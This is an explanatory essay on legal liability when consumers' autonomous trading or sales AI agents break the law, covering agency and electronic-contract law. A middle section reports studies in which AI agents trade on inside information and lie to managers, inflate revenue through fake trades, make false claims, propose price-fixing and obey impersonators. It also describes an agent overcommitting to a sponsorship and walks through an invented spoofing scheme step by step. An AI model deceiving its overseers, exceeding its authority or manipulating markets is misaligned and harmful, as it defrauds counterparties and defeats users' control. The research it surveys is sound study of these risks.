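# Who answers legally when a consumer's autonomous trading or sales agent breaks the law

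## What is a consumer's trading or sales agent, and who could answer for it?

An AI agent is software that takes a goal from a person and chooses and carries out the steps itself. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about a share, an agent with access to a brokerage account can buy it. In a note on US law, the law firm Baker McKenzie quotes the OECD's description of AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their surroundings with some autonomy, use tools to reach a goal and adapt as conditions change.

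In 2026 several large companies began offering consumers autonomous agents that trade shares, shop with the customer's card or sell the customer's second-hand goods. A trading agent can manipulate a share price, and a sales agent can lie to a buyer. The customer may find out only afterwards. The legal question is then who, if anyone, must honour the deal, compensate for the loss or face punishment.

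### From an instruction to a trade

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, launched Agentic Trading, which lets a customer's AI agent buy and sell shares, and the Agentic Credit Card, which lets the agent shop (Robinhood, 2026, *Robinhood is Now Open to Agents*). Customers bring their own agent, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, and give it the address of a Robinhood server. The agent and the server communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents use outside services. The customer then logs in and opens a separate account for the agent.

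One sample instruction in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* is to buy $100 of a certain share every time its price drops 2% or more in a day. The agent's language model turns that instruction into a plan to look up the price, compare it with the last close, place an order if the price has fallen enough, and check again later. The model can reach the market only through commands, or "tools", that Robinhood's server accepts. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists these commands, which include fetching live prices for up to 20 shares, simulating an order to check for warnings, placing an order, and cancelling one that is still open. After each command, the model reads the result and picks the next one.

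A vaguer goal leaves the model more to fill in. In another of Robinhood's samples, the user asks for a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain without naming a share, price or date. A customer can also type "Just make money", though The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* notes that this is not on the list of samples yet.

The separate account limits what the agent can lose, because the agent can trade only with money the user has put there. But an outside agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the user's Robinhood accounts. At launch the agent could only buy shares and sell shares it already held. Robinhood added options trading within weeks, according to The Information, a technology news site.

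Whether a human sees an order before it reaches the market depends on the settings. Robinhood warns that an outside agent can place trades without confirmation if the user has told it to act without asking. The comparison site Finder notes that Robinhood's own approval setting for outside agents had not yet reached every customer. In late September, Robinhood (2026) announced a second version, Robinhood Agents, in *Robinhood Puts the Power of Hedge Funds in Every Trader's Pocket*. This version runs inside the broker's app and needs no outside connection. By default, the user must approve each trade, but the user can turn this requirement off at any time. A planned feature called Loops will repeat a strategy around the clock, which gives users who want overnight trades a reason to turn approval off.

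The credit card follows the same pattern. The agent gets a virtual card with its own number, the user sets a spending limit, and the user chooses whether to approve each purchase. To stop the agent, the user taps a button to disconnect it or deletes the virtual card. A phone notification follows each trade. That is a real off switch, but a notification arrives after the trade, and Robinhood's own disclosures concede that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". (The same disclosures put the risk of the agent's orders on the customer.)

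Robinhood also promises that if a trade looks wrong, its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did, which would be important in a dispute. But its launch announcement did not explain how staff would see an instruction that the customer had typed into another company's chatbot.

### How many people use them

Agentic trading is growing fast from a small base. Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July 2026, The Information reported, compared with 27.7 million customers in total. By 29 September, over 150,000 Robinhood customers had such accounts, and their agents used the company's tools almost 30 million times a day. That is roughly 200 uses per customer per day, but price checks count as uses, so the number of trades must be far lower. In October the company told investors that these accounts held more than $250 million,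 according to a Chinese-language transcript of the call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Divided by the September customer count, that is just under $1,700 per customer. This fits what a Robinhood vice president told The Information in July, that customers were mostly experimenting and some used the accounts more for research than for trading.

General-purpose assistants reach many more people. Meta's Muse is free and can fill in forms and pay bills for users who connect it to their email, bank accounts and other services (*Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence*, 2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

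OpenAI's equivalent is a set of agents called Dots. On 2 December 2026, the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, when access had previously started at $100, and brought them to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Each Dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working when the user closes the app. With permission, it can also fill in the user's saved passwords (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests, among other jobs, having a Dot build a website for a user's side business and then look for customers.

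OpenAI controls spending more strictly than Robinhood does. A Dot that pays through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment service for US subscribers, never receives the card details, and the user must approve every purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, according to Steele (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. The potential market is large, since OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

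In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto man, used Meta's agent Muse to handle a keyboard listing on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's site for second-hand goods. Muse negotiated a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that anyone was coming (Sood, 2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*). Robb was out, and the buyer waited about 20 minutes before leaving with nothing. Robb had given Muse standing permission to answer Marketplace messages but had expected it to ask again before a visit, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). When Sood wrote, Meta was still investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. The harm was trivial, but a permission that a user grants once, for one purpose, can cover much more than the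 user had in mind.

### Who could answer, and in what way

Four parties connected to the agent are possible defendants. The user is the private person who sets the goal and lets the agent act. The developer is the company that builds and supplies the agent or the model inside it. A broker is the licensed firm that carries a user's orders to a market, and a marketplace is the site where a user's goods meet buyers. Baker McKenzie expects US courts and regulators to look generally to the people and companies behind an agent, but this doesn't settle which of them would be liable. Whether the agent itself could be a defendant is a separate question.

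One company can hold more than one of these roles. When a Robinhood customer connects Claude, Anthropic is the developer and Robinhood is the broker. If the customer uses Robinhood Agents instead, Robinhood also supplies the agent, which runs on an AI company's model. In Robb's case, Meta both built the agent and ran the marketplace.

"Answering" can mean three things. The mildest is being bound by a deal, such as having to hand over the phone at the agreed price or pay for the shares. This depends on attribution, which means legally treating an act or statement as a particular person's. When one human acts for another, agency law governs attribution. The one who acts is called the legal agent, and the one they act for is called the principal. The word "agent" causes confusion because software engineers borrowed it without its legal meaning, in which an agent is a person or a company.

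Then there is compensation, where someone who has lost money sues to get it back. What the claimant must prove varies a lot:

- Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take, causing harm. A driver who reads messages at the wheel and hits a cyclist is negligent.
- Strict liability does not depend on fault. Where it applies to a defective product, the injured person has to prove the defect and the harm, and the maker's carefulness is no defence.
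- Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrong because of the relation between them. An employer pays when its delivery driver causes a crash on the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

A claimant can win on any of these grounds and still collect nothing if the defendant cannot pay. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, and a private user is more likely than a broker to be one.

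The last way to answer for an agent is through punishment, either a regulator's fine or a criminal conviction. The defendant's state of mind often decides these cases. US securities fraud requires scienter, which means intent or, in many cases, recklessness. EU and UK law group the main trading offences as market abuse, which covers market manipulation, insider dealing and the unlawful disclosure of inside information. Insider dealing is trading on non-public information that would probably move the price, such as a takeover tip from a friend at a bank. US law usually also requires that someone breached a duty by using the information or passing it on.

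One event does not have to trigger all three. A person can be bound by a deal that broke no law, and a regulator can fine someone over a trade without identifying anyone who lost by it.

### Maya's $180

Maya is an invented user. She puts $20,000 into an account for her AI agent, lets it trade without asking her, and types "make money". The agent picks a thinly traded share and does the following:

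1. It buys 3,000 shares at $1.00, for $3,000.
2. It places bids, which are offers to buy, for 12,000 more at about $1.02. The cheapest remaining seller wants more than that, so the bids wait in the order book, the list of unfilled orders that other traders can see.
3. Other traders notice demand for 12,000 shares where there had been little. They conclude that a large buyer has arrived and that the price is about to rise, so they raise their own bids to get in first. The best bid climbs to $1.06.
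4. The agent sells its 3,000 shares to those bidders at $1.06, for $3,180.
5. It cancels its own bids.

The profit is six cents on each of 3,000 shares, or $180. If the price falls back to $1.00, the people who bought at $1.06 will have lost $180 in total.

This pattern is spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others misjudge supply or demand. The spoofer's risk is that somebody might accept the bids, which here would leave Maya with 12,000 unwanted shares at a cost of about $12,240. That risk falls as the trick works, because sellers take the best price first. Once others are bidding $1.04 or $1.06, sellers will accept those bids before the agent's bids at $1.02.

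None of the steps looks strange on its own. Honest traders often cancel orders because prices move and they change their minds. An agent that placed the bids in order to buy 12,000 more shares, then cancelled them and took a profit when the price jumped, would leave the same list of orders. The two cases differ in the intention behind the bids when they were placed, and Maya had no intention about them because she did not know they existed.

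She might not find out quickly, either. Each step fetches prices, places an order or cancels one, using only commands of the kind Robinhood offers. If her broker sent notifications of trades, as Robinhood does, her phone would probably show a purchase and a sale at a small profit. She would have to open the account's order history to see the 12,000-share bid, because it never became a trade.

### Tom's 41 phones

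In another invented example, Tom wants to sell a used phone through an online marketplace. The phone has been repaired and is worth $250. He asks his AI agent to sell it and lets the agent write the listing and deal with buyers. The agent describes the phone as "never repaired", and a buyer pays $400, which is $150 more than it is worth. Tom did not write the description or read it before the sale.

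Pleased with the price, Tom keeps the agent running, and it later sells 40 more phones for him. Apart from the issue of the lie, that many sales could make Tom a business seller, a person who sells in the course of trade, even though he has never thought of himself as running a business. (EU and UK statutes say "trader", which here has nothing to do with shares.) Consumer law puts duties on business sellers that it does not put on people selling a few unwanted belongings.

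## How do AI agents come to break the law without being told to?

Maya typed "make money" and Tom asked his agent to sell a phone, but neither told an agent to break a rule. An agent with a lawful goal can still pursue it by unlawful means, misunderstand its instructions, get the facts wrong, act on an outsider's lie, or end up colluding with other agents. Researchers have produced all of these behaviors in tests. Real incidents are rarer, and the best-documented ones are mistakes rather than crimes.

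### Unlawful means to a lawful goal

In 2023 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of a simulated share portfolio. *Artificial Insider* (Manabat, 2026) describes how the researchers put GPT-4 under pressure. A manager emailed that the company was doing badly, GPT-4's searches for safer trades found nothing, and a colleague forecast a market downturn. Then an employee passed on a tip about a coming merger, adding that GPT-4 must not trade on it. In some runs GPT-4 traded anyway, gave its manager a false reason and repeated it when questioned. It usually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the trade was illegal.

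Researchers still use the insider-trading test, though GPT-4 is long out of date. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reran it on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. Over 14,000 single-agent runs, the study varied the pressure and the general instructions, which ranged from "ethical" to "ruthless". No instruction told the agent to use the tip, yet it did so in 35.4% of runs. In 91% of those runs it then hid the tip from its manager, and it almost never told the truth when asked directly. When three agents shared the job (one gathered information, one advised and one decided), the rate of insider trades rose to 68.2%.

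All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are much weaker than the ones people now connect to a broker, so 35.4% is not a forecast for Maya's account.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) tested newer models in a simulated coffee trade. Two AI agents ran rival roasting firms, and each had to bring in $20,000 of revenue within 30 days or lose its job. The agents could choose how to reach the target. On the first day, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed that each firm sell the other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Both would then book $30,000 of revenue without finding a real customer.

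Whether such a swap went ahead depended on which model the rival used. A second GPT-6 Astra agreed in all three runs, as did Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed in two, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. Three runs per pairing is a tiny sample, but the differences are large.

In the same benchmark, Sugiura and colleagues saw no misconduct when the agents only had to maximise profit, with no target and no threat. Under the revenue target, adding one sentence to the prompt, either an audit warning or a ban on fraud, stopped the inflated trades. Maya's instruction to "make money" is closer to the plain profit goal than to the threat, so on this evidence fraud by her agent would be unusual.

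How often agents break rules without being told to probably depends on the model. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests models in 40 scenarios where a performance target conflicts with a legal, ethical or safety rule. Violation rates ranged from 0.0% to 62.8% across models. When asked afterwards, models often judged their own conduct unethical.

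None of these tests involved spoofing. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes the result closest to Maya's case. A trading program that learned by trial and error controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social network. The program learned to manipulate another trader that followed the mood of the posts, and its profit rose by about 50%. Trial-and-error learning reinforces any profitable behavior, whether the profit comes from a good forecast or from fooling someone. The comparison is loose, though, because Maya's agent does not retrain itself on her results.

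### Mistakes about instructions and facts

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent, Lobstar Wilde, a crypto wallet holding $50,000 and the goal of turning it into $1 million. "Told him make no mistakes," Pash wrote in a post quoted by the crypto site HODL FM (2026). Within three days a stranger on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, a few hundred dollars in the cryptocurrency Solana, to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent sent its entire holding of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that starts as a joke, instead of a small tip.

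The agent put the loss at about $250,000, according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026). SolanaFloor, another crypto site, valued the coins at $441,000 but reported that the recipient got only about $40,000 for them. According to SolanaFloor, Pash's retrospective attributed the loss to a crash in the agent's session, after which the agent lost track of what the wallet held.

Giving away one's own coins is legal, and Pash is hardly a typical consumer, but the case shows why an instruction like "make no mistakes" achieves so little. The agent was pursuing the right goal but was wrong about the balance. An instruction to "obey the law" would have the same weakness whenever the legality of an act depends on a fact that the agent has wrong.

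Loose instructions cause a different kind of mistake. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos and woke up to find that it had agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship. Matt Robb's unexpected keyboard buyer is a milder example.

The most useful evidence for Tom is about false statements. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 emails between AI agents running rival vending-machine businesses. The agents were told to run their business profitably, but not whether to be honest. The researchers classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned because they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. About two-thirds of those were false claims that the simulation's records contradicted.

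It is hard to say whether these were lies. In 137 cases an agent made a false claim about a payment that it could have checked with its banking tool. In 73% of those cases it had looked at its bank record within the previous simulated day. Yet when an AI judge read summaries of the agents' reasoning, it found no false claim with a stated intent to deceive (two other AI judges found four and five). The summaries are incomplete, so an agent could have intended to deceive without its summary showing it. Li and colleagues can show that the agents rarely checked first, since only about one in five emails with a checkable claim came straight after a relevant check.

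These emails went to competitors, not customers, so they are indirect evidence about an agent that writes sales listings. Still, "never repaired" is the kind of claim an agent might make without checking. Tom's agent made up a detail that helps sell phones, unless he had mentioned the repair, in which case it contradicted him. The buyer overpaid either way, but whether Tom mentioned the repair could matter in deciding who was at fault.

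### Lies told to the agent

Outsiders can also feed an agent false information. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), researchers gave three language models a shareholding and a single unsourced report that the company was under investigation over its accounts. All three sold the whole position. They also sold everything each time the researchers replayed a real hoax, a fake press release from 2000 about the company Emulex. But the original hoax fooled people too, and Emulex lost $2.2 billion of market value within 16 minutes. The test also asked the models for one immediate order and did not ask them to check the facts.

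A user whose agent sells because of a hoax is mostly a victim, but the user's legal trouble starts when an outsider gets the agent to harm someone else. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had 20 AI researchers spend two weeks trying to break agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had their own email and chat accounts. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and fell for impersonators. In one case study, agents passed on libellous claims. In other cases they resisted, for instance by refusing to help forge emails. Shapira and colleagues selected eleven revealing failures and did not measure how often the agents failed. Humans also started most of the agents' actions, so these agents were less independent than one that trades without prompting.

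### Collusion without a meeting

Individual users have little chance of noticing collusion, because each agent's conduct can look harmless on its own. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which a few large traders know what an asset is really worth. If they all trade hard on that knowledge, the price soon reflects it and little profit remains. If they all hold back, each earns more. Dou and colleagues handed the traders' decisions to simple programs that learn by trial and error and cannot communicate. The programs learned to hold back, and how they did so depended on the market:

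- Where random trading by others was light and prices tracked value only loosely, a large price move suggested that somebody had traded hard. The programs learned to answer by trading hard themselves. That cut everyone's profit, so breaking ranks did not pay.
- Where random trading was heavy or prices tracked value closely, bold strategies sometimes lost badly through bad luck. A program that suffered such a loss dropped the strategy and didn't test it again, so it never learned that the loss was a fluke. All the programs ended up timid, which happened to be profitable for the group. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

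Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper disclaims any agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the word, which matters in competition law. But the investors on the other side of these trades lose money whether or not the conduct is called collusion.

The bigger problem is that the result may not apply to consumers' agents. Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. Their programs are not language models, they all use the same algorithm, and each trades enough to move the price. Maya can move the price only in a thinly traded share. Thousands of users running the same model might resemble the simulated market more closely, but nobody seems to have tested this with real accounts.

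Language models can also collude when setting shop prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that models pricing for competing sellers could reach prices above the competitive level on their own, and that the wording of the prompt affected how much they colluded. In a pricing game in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), models told to maximise profit and avoid collusion earned no more than the competitive profit. Collusion also seems to weaken when the agents differ from one another, as they usually do in real markets. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Keppo and colleagues that found this effect.

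Agents that can write to each other may propose a cartel. In the vending-machine simulation, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 emailed a rival to suggest charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, "to keep margins healthy for everyone". About 2.6% of all the emails involved some form of collusion.

The wording of a proposal can also affect whether an agent goes along with it. *A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) re-created a real silver price-fixing case, with Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, playing a Deutsche Bank trader. When the rival bank asked in neutral terms for help pushing the price down, the model traded in the requested direction 5% of the time (3 of 60 requests). When the rival added that both banks were losing money and that it was counting on the model to fix this, the model did so 33% of the time. These figures count trades and do not establish intent,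 and larger models may be harder to sway. But Maya could not control how a stranger's agent words its messages, and she would probably never see them.

### Foreseeable to whom?

Whether someone has to pay for an agent's act can depend on whether they could have foreseen it. Simulations cannot show how often deployed agents break the law, because the researchers choose how much pressure the agents face and give them the opportunity to break it. The revenue target in CoffeeBench, for example, was higher than any model had reached without a target. Manabat, writing in May 2026, knew of no real case of a misaligned AI system trading on inside information. This is weak reassurance, because a person overseeing a real agent would not know that there was a tip to look for. Apollo's researchers knew which trade to examine because they had planted the tip.

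The tests show that certain types of breach are possible. Yao takes seriously an argument by the scholar Lior that a court can treat this class of failure as foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted the particular failure. Yao thinks this helps show that somebody owed a duty of care, but does not settle how to divide the fault between user and developer.

It may also help with that, because the two know different things. A developer can run thousands of trials before release and has had published warnings about insider trading since 2023. Sugiura and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on one of its own models as evidence that agents in business simulations fix prices or mislead suppliers. A developer should not be surprised when a trading agent manipulates a market, even though no developer could predict that Maya's agent would bid for 12,000 shares on a particular morning.

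Maya knows less about models and more about her own set-up. She chose the open-ended goal and let the agent trade without asking her. She could foresee losing money, since brokers warn of that, but someone who has never heard of spoofing could hardly foresee an agent doing it. She could have told the agent to stay within the law. A line like that was enough in CoffeeBench, but in the Apollo test an explicit warning did not always stop GPT-4. In the rerun by Onyame and colleagues, teams of agents with ethical instructions traded on the tip and kept lying about it in 80% of runs under the heaviest pressure.

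Tom has a weaker excuse. He knew about the repair, he could have read the listing in a minute, and exaggeration is a familiar problem in second-hand sales. His excuse gets weaker still if the first buyer complains and he leaves the agent running to sell another 40 phones, because he can no longer say that a false listing surprised him.

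## Is the user bound by what the agent says and agrees?

What Tom could have foreseen matters much less to whether he has to honour a sale than to whether he is liable for carelessness, because a contract can bind a person who took every care. The buyer only has to show that the agent's words legally count as Tom's. A lawyer can argue this by analogy with people who act for others, or by treating the agent as a tool, so that its message is Tom's just as a letter from his printer would be. The two arguments give the same result for an ordinary sale, but they can give different results when the agent agrees to something its user never wanted.

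### How one person binds another

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US case law that judges often follow, defines agency by mutual consent. The principal agrees that the legal agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the legal agent agrees to do so. A legal agent who has authority can then make contracts for the principal.

Actual authority comes from what the principal tells or shows the legal agent. It can be express, or it can be implied where the instructions leave gaps. Implied authority covers whatever the legal agent reasonably understands the task to need. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), someone is told to send a document by 10 a.m. the next day for no more than $100. They may choose a $95 courier over the $75 post, because the instructions didn't name a service. If they spend $150, they have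 exceeded their authority and owe the extra $50 themselves. Under the Restatement, a legal agent is also expected to interpret instructions sensibly and, as Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents*, sometimes to go back to the principal and ask.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a user's settings and permission toggles could serve as express instructions to an AI agent. A user who repeatedly lets the agent do a certain kind of task may also give it implied authority to do that kind of task. Answering a buyer's messages usually means discussing price and pickup, so a court could find that the permission Matt Robb gave Muse covered both.

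Apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the legal agent has authority. A shop owner who puts an assistant behind the till cannot cancel a sale because of an instruction the customer never heard. But the assistant's own claims to have authority are not enough. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a UK customer who reportedly spent an hour talking a small firm's chatbot into an 80% discount, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The story comes from a social media post and no court ruled on it, but a customer who had to work that hard for a discount would struggle to claim that he reasonably believed the owner had approved it.

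The last route is ratification. A principal who knowingly keeps the benefits of an unauthorised deal becomes bound as if they had authorised it from the start. They have to accept the whole deal or none of it.

If none of these applies, the principal is not bound, and the third party can usually sue the human who claimed to have authority.

### Why software does not fit

An AI agent cannot fill the agent's role in this arrangement, because it cannot consent to act for Maya and she cannot sue it afterwards. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, adds that software cannot form agreements, hold property or forfeit a licence, and that programming it to behave dutifully does not give it a legal duty. The Restatement's commentary also treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent, even when the program malfunctions in a way nobody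 anticipated.

The definition matters because agency law divides losses among three people, and when the agent is software there are only two. In the courier example, there is no human agent to pay the extra $50. Likewise, a seller who relied on an AI agent's unauthorised promise has no dishonest or careless intermediary to sue, so the seller or the user bears the loss unless one of them can recover it from the developer.

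A court could treat the company behind the software, rather than the software itself, as the legal agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* considers this the only plausible fit in its example of a literary agency that uses AI to pitch authors' books. US litigation offers some support. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims on the theory that Workday, which supplied screening software, was an agent of the employers using it. A consumer would find this argument harder to make, because a company selling a general-purpose assistant will reply that it agreed to supply software, not to represent anyone, and its terms of service will probably support that.

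### The agent as an instrument

Legislators mostly treated the program as a means of communication instead. The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that a person uses to start or answer a transaction without reviewing each step. Baker McKenzie thinks the definition is broad enough to cover modern AI agents. Under the Act, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent made it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

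Under the Act, a contract can be formed without a human directly involved, but the proviso leaves open the harder question of when the program's action is attributable to Maya or Tom. A court could answer it by applying the tool theory or the limits on authority from agency law.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, is more explicit. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human, as Tom's agent did when it sold the phone. According to the drafters' comments, whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, since the tool has no will of its own.

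UETA's rule on errors, in section 10, does not help a user whose own agent makes a mistake. It lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent cancel the transaction if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return whatever arrived, and not have benefited from it. The rule suits a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a retailer's website. Tom could not use it against his buyer, although the buyer could use it against him. He would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which mainly helps if the other side knew, or had reason to know, that something had gone wrong.

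The newest text is UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). UNCITRAL is the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws, which bind nobody until a country enacts them. Article 7 has three steps:

- If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies.
- Otherwise the action belongs to the person who "uses the system for that purpose".
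- A court cannot refuse to attribute an action solely because the outcome was unexpected.

Article 8 limits this. The other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

The traders on the other side of Maya's purchase and sale never see her or her agent. Whether she is bound probably depends on the agreed procedure. If her customer agreement treats orders from a connected agent as her own, she would be bound by both trades.

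Businesses are getting more detailed rules. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard clauses for the European Law Institute, with UNCITRAL, in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The clauses cover only deals between businesses, and Maya and Tom are unlikely to negotiate anything similar for themselves.

### Two cases about firms

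In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in 2024, the airline's website chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a discounted bereavement fare within 90 days after his flight. He followed the advice, but Air Canada refused the claim because its policy did not allow it. The airline argued, as Hinojosa recounts, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and awarded damages of about C$650. The tribunal did not expect Moffatt to check one part of the website against another.

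The tribunal decided the Air Canada chatbot case on negligent misrepresentation, which means giving false information without reasonable care, although Hinojosa treats it as an example of apparent authority. Air Canada could be liable even if nobody there knew what the chatbot had said.

I would not lean on it too heavily for Tom.

The tribunal in the Air Canada case handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada had also chosen the chatbot, put its own brand on it and had staff who could test it, none of which is true of a man selling a phone. The rejection of the airline's defence does carry over, because a consumer can hardly blame an agent as a separate person if a company cannot.

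Singapore's Court of Appeal decided *Quoine v B2C2*, a case about contractual mistake, in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program written by one of its directors, who had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the program lacked market data. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off its supply of outside prices, and its system began force-selling some customers' positions. B2C2's program sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

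Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers on the other side had traded by mistake and B2C2 knew it. No human at B2C2 was watching the trades, so the majority asked what the director who wrote the program knew or believed between writing it and the trades. He had not set the fallback price to exploit somebody's mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine was in breach for reversing them. One judge, Lord Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the facts, and any trader would have seen that the price was absurd.

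The majority's test worked because B2C2's program was deterministic and did only what the director had written. Tom wrote no program, and the engineers who trained his agent's model know nothing about his phone. Looking at the user's knowledge instead would produce odd results. Suppose a consumer's shopping agent finds a $2,000 laptop mispriced at $20 and buys it while the user is asleep. The seller could not show that the user knew about the mistake, even if the agent had written in its reasoning that the price was an obvious error. Lord Mance's approach would let the seller out of the contract, and seems to fit better when software can recognise a mistake its user never sees. The trial judge in *Quoine* left the question open for AI that could be said to have a mind of its own.

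### The Davos sponsorship

Sebastian Heyneman runs a tiny startup in San Francisco. His agent agreed to a Davos sponsorship overnight, after texting people connected with the event, the World Economic Forum, and having a long exchange with a Swiss businessman. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), the agent promised to pay 24,000 Swiss francs against Heyneman's instructions, and he could not afford it. Yao writes that organisers threatened to bar him and that he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. No court ruled on the deal, but it is a good test of the theories because they lead to different results.

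Heyneman should win on the issue of actual authority. A request for a speaking slot or some meetings does not naturally authorize a five-figure payment, and a human assistant would have waited until he woke up. Yao takes the same view of the request.

Apparent authority depends on what the businessman saw. If he knew he was texting with an AI agent, he had reason to ask for confirmation before relying on such a large promise. If he thought he was texting with Heyneman, the doctrine fits badly, because he did not believe that any agent was involved. He would do better to argue that a contract depends on how a reasonable reader would understand the messages, and that such a reader would have thought Heyneman was agreeing.

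Heyneman probably did not ratify the original deal, because he said he could not pay, and the smaller sum he paid later looks like a new deal. If he had turned up and used a sponsor's privileges without objecting, he might have owed the full amount.

The tool theory is the least favorable to the user. Under E-SIGN and UETA, he could not object that no human reviewed the agreement. Under Article 7 of the UNCITRAL model law, a surprising result alone would not release him. He could argue that he used the system to get meetings, so he was not using it "for that purpose" when it bought a sponsorship, but that reading would leave the rule on unexpected outcomes with little effect. His best argument would rest on Article 8 or the law of mistake, and for either he would need to show that the businessman knew, or should have known, that the user had not meant to agree.

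Agency law is more favourable to the user than the tool theory, but only the tool theory strictly applies to software. A court that found the tool theory too harsh could use the word "attributable" in E-SIGN to apply agency law's limits on authority. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the question of when consumers authorise an agent to bind them is unsettled.

### Should agency law be the model at all?

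Even scholars who accept that software cannot be a legal agent disagree about how much use agency law is. Kolt uses it to identify what goes wrong when people delegate. His example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, a more ambitious version of Maya's "make money". Kolt sees three main problems:

- **Information.** The user cannot easily tell what the agent is capable of beforehand, or whether it behaved properly afterwards. A human agent must report important facts to the principal, but researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows".
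- **Discretion.** The instruction leaves out which goods to sell, to whom and by what methods. The agent has to fill in the rest, and a rule against illegal conduct helps only with the clearest cases.
- **Loyalty.** An AI agent may have no interests of its own, but a company built it for profit. It could use the customer's private information for marketing, for instance.

Kolt also rejects the older comparison of such programs with typewriters and fax machines, because current systems can deceive people and withhold information. This is a fair objection to the tool theory as a description, but a weaker one to its legal result, since a person can be responsible for a tool that behaves unpredictably. Kolt does not think agency law can simply replace the tool theory either, because agency law usually relies on incentives, monitoring and penalties, which may not work on software that acts very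 fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

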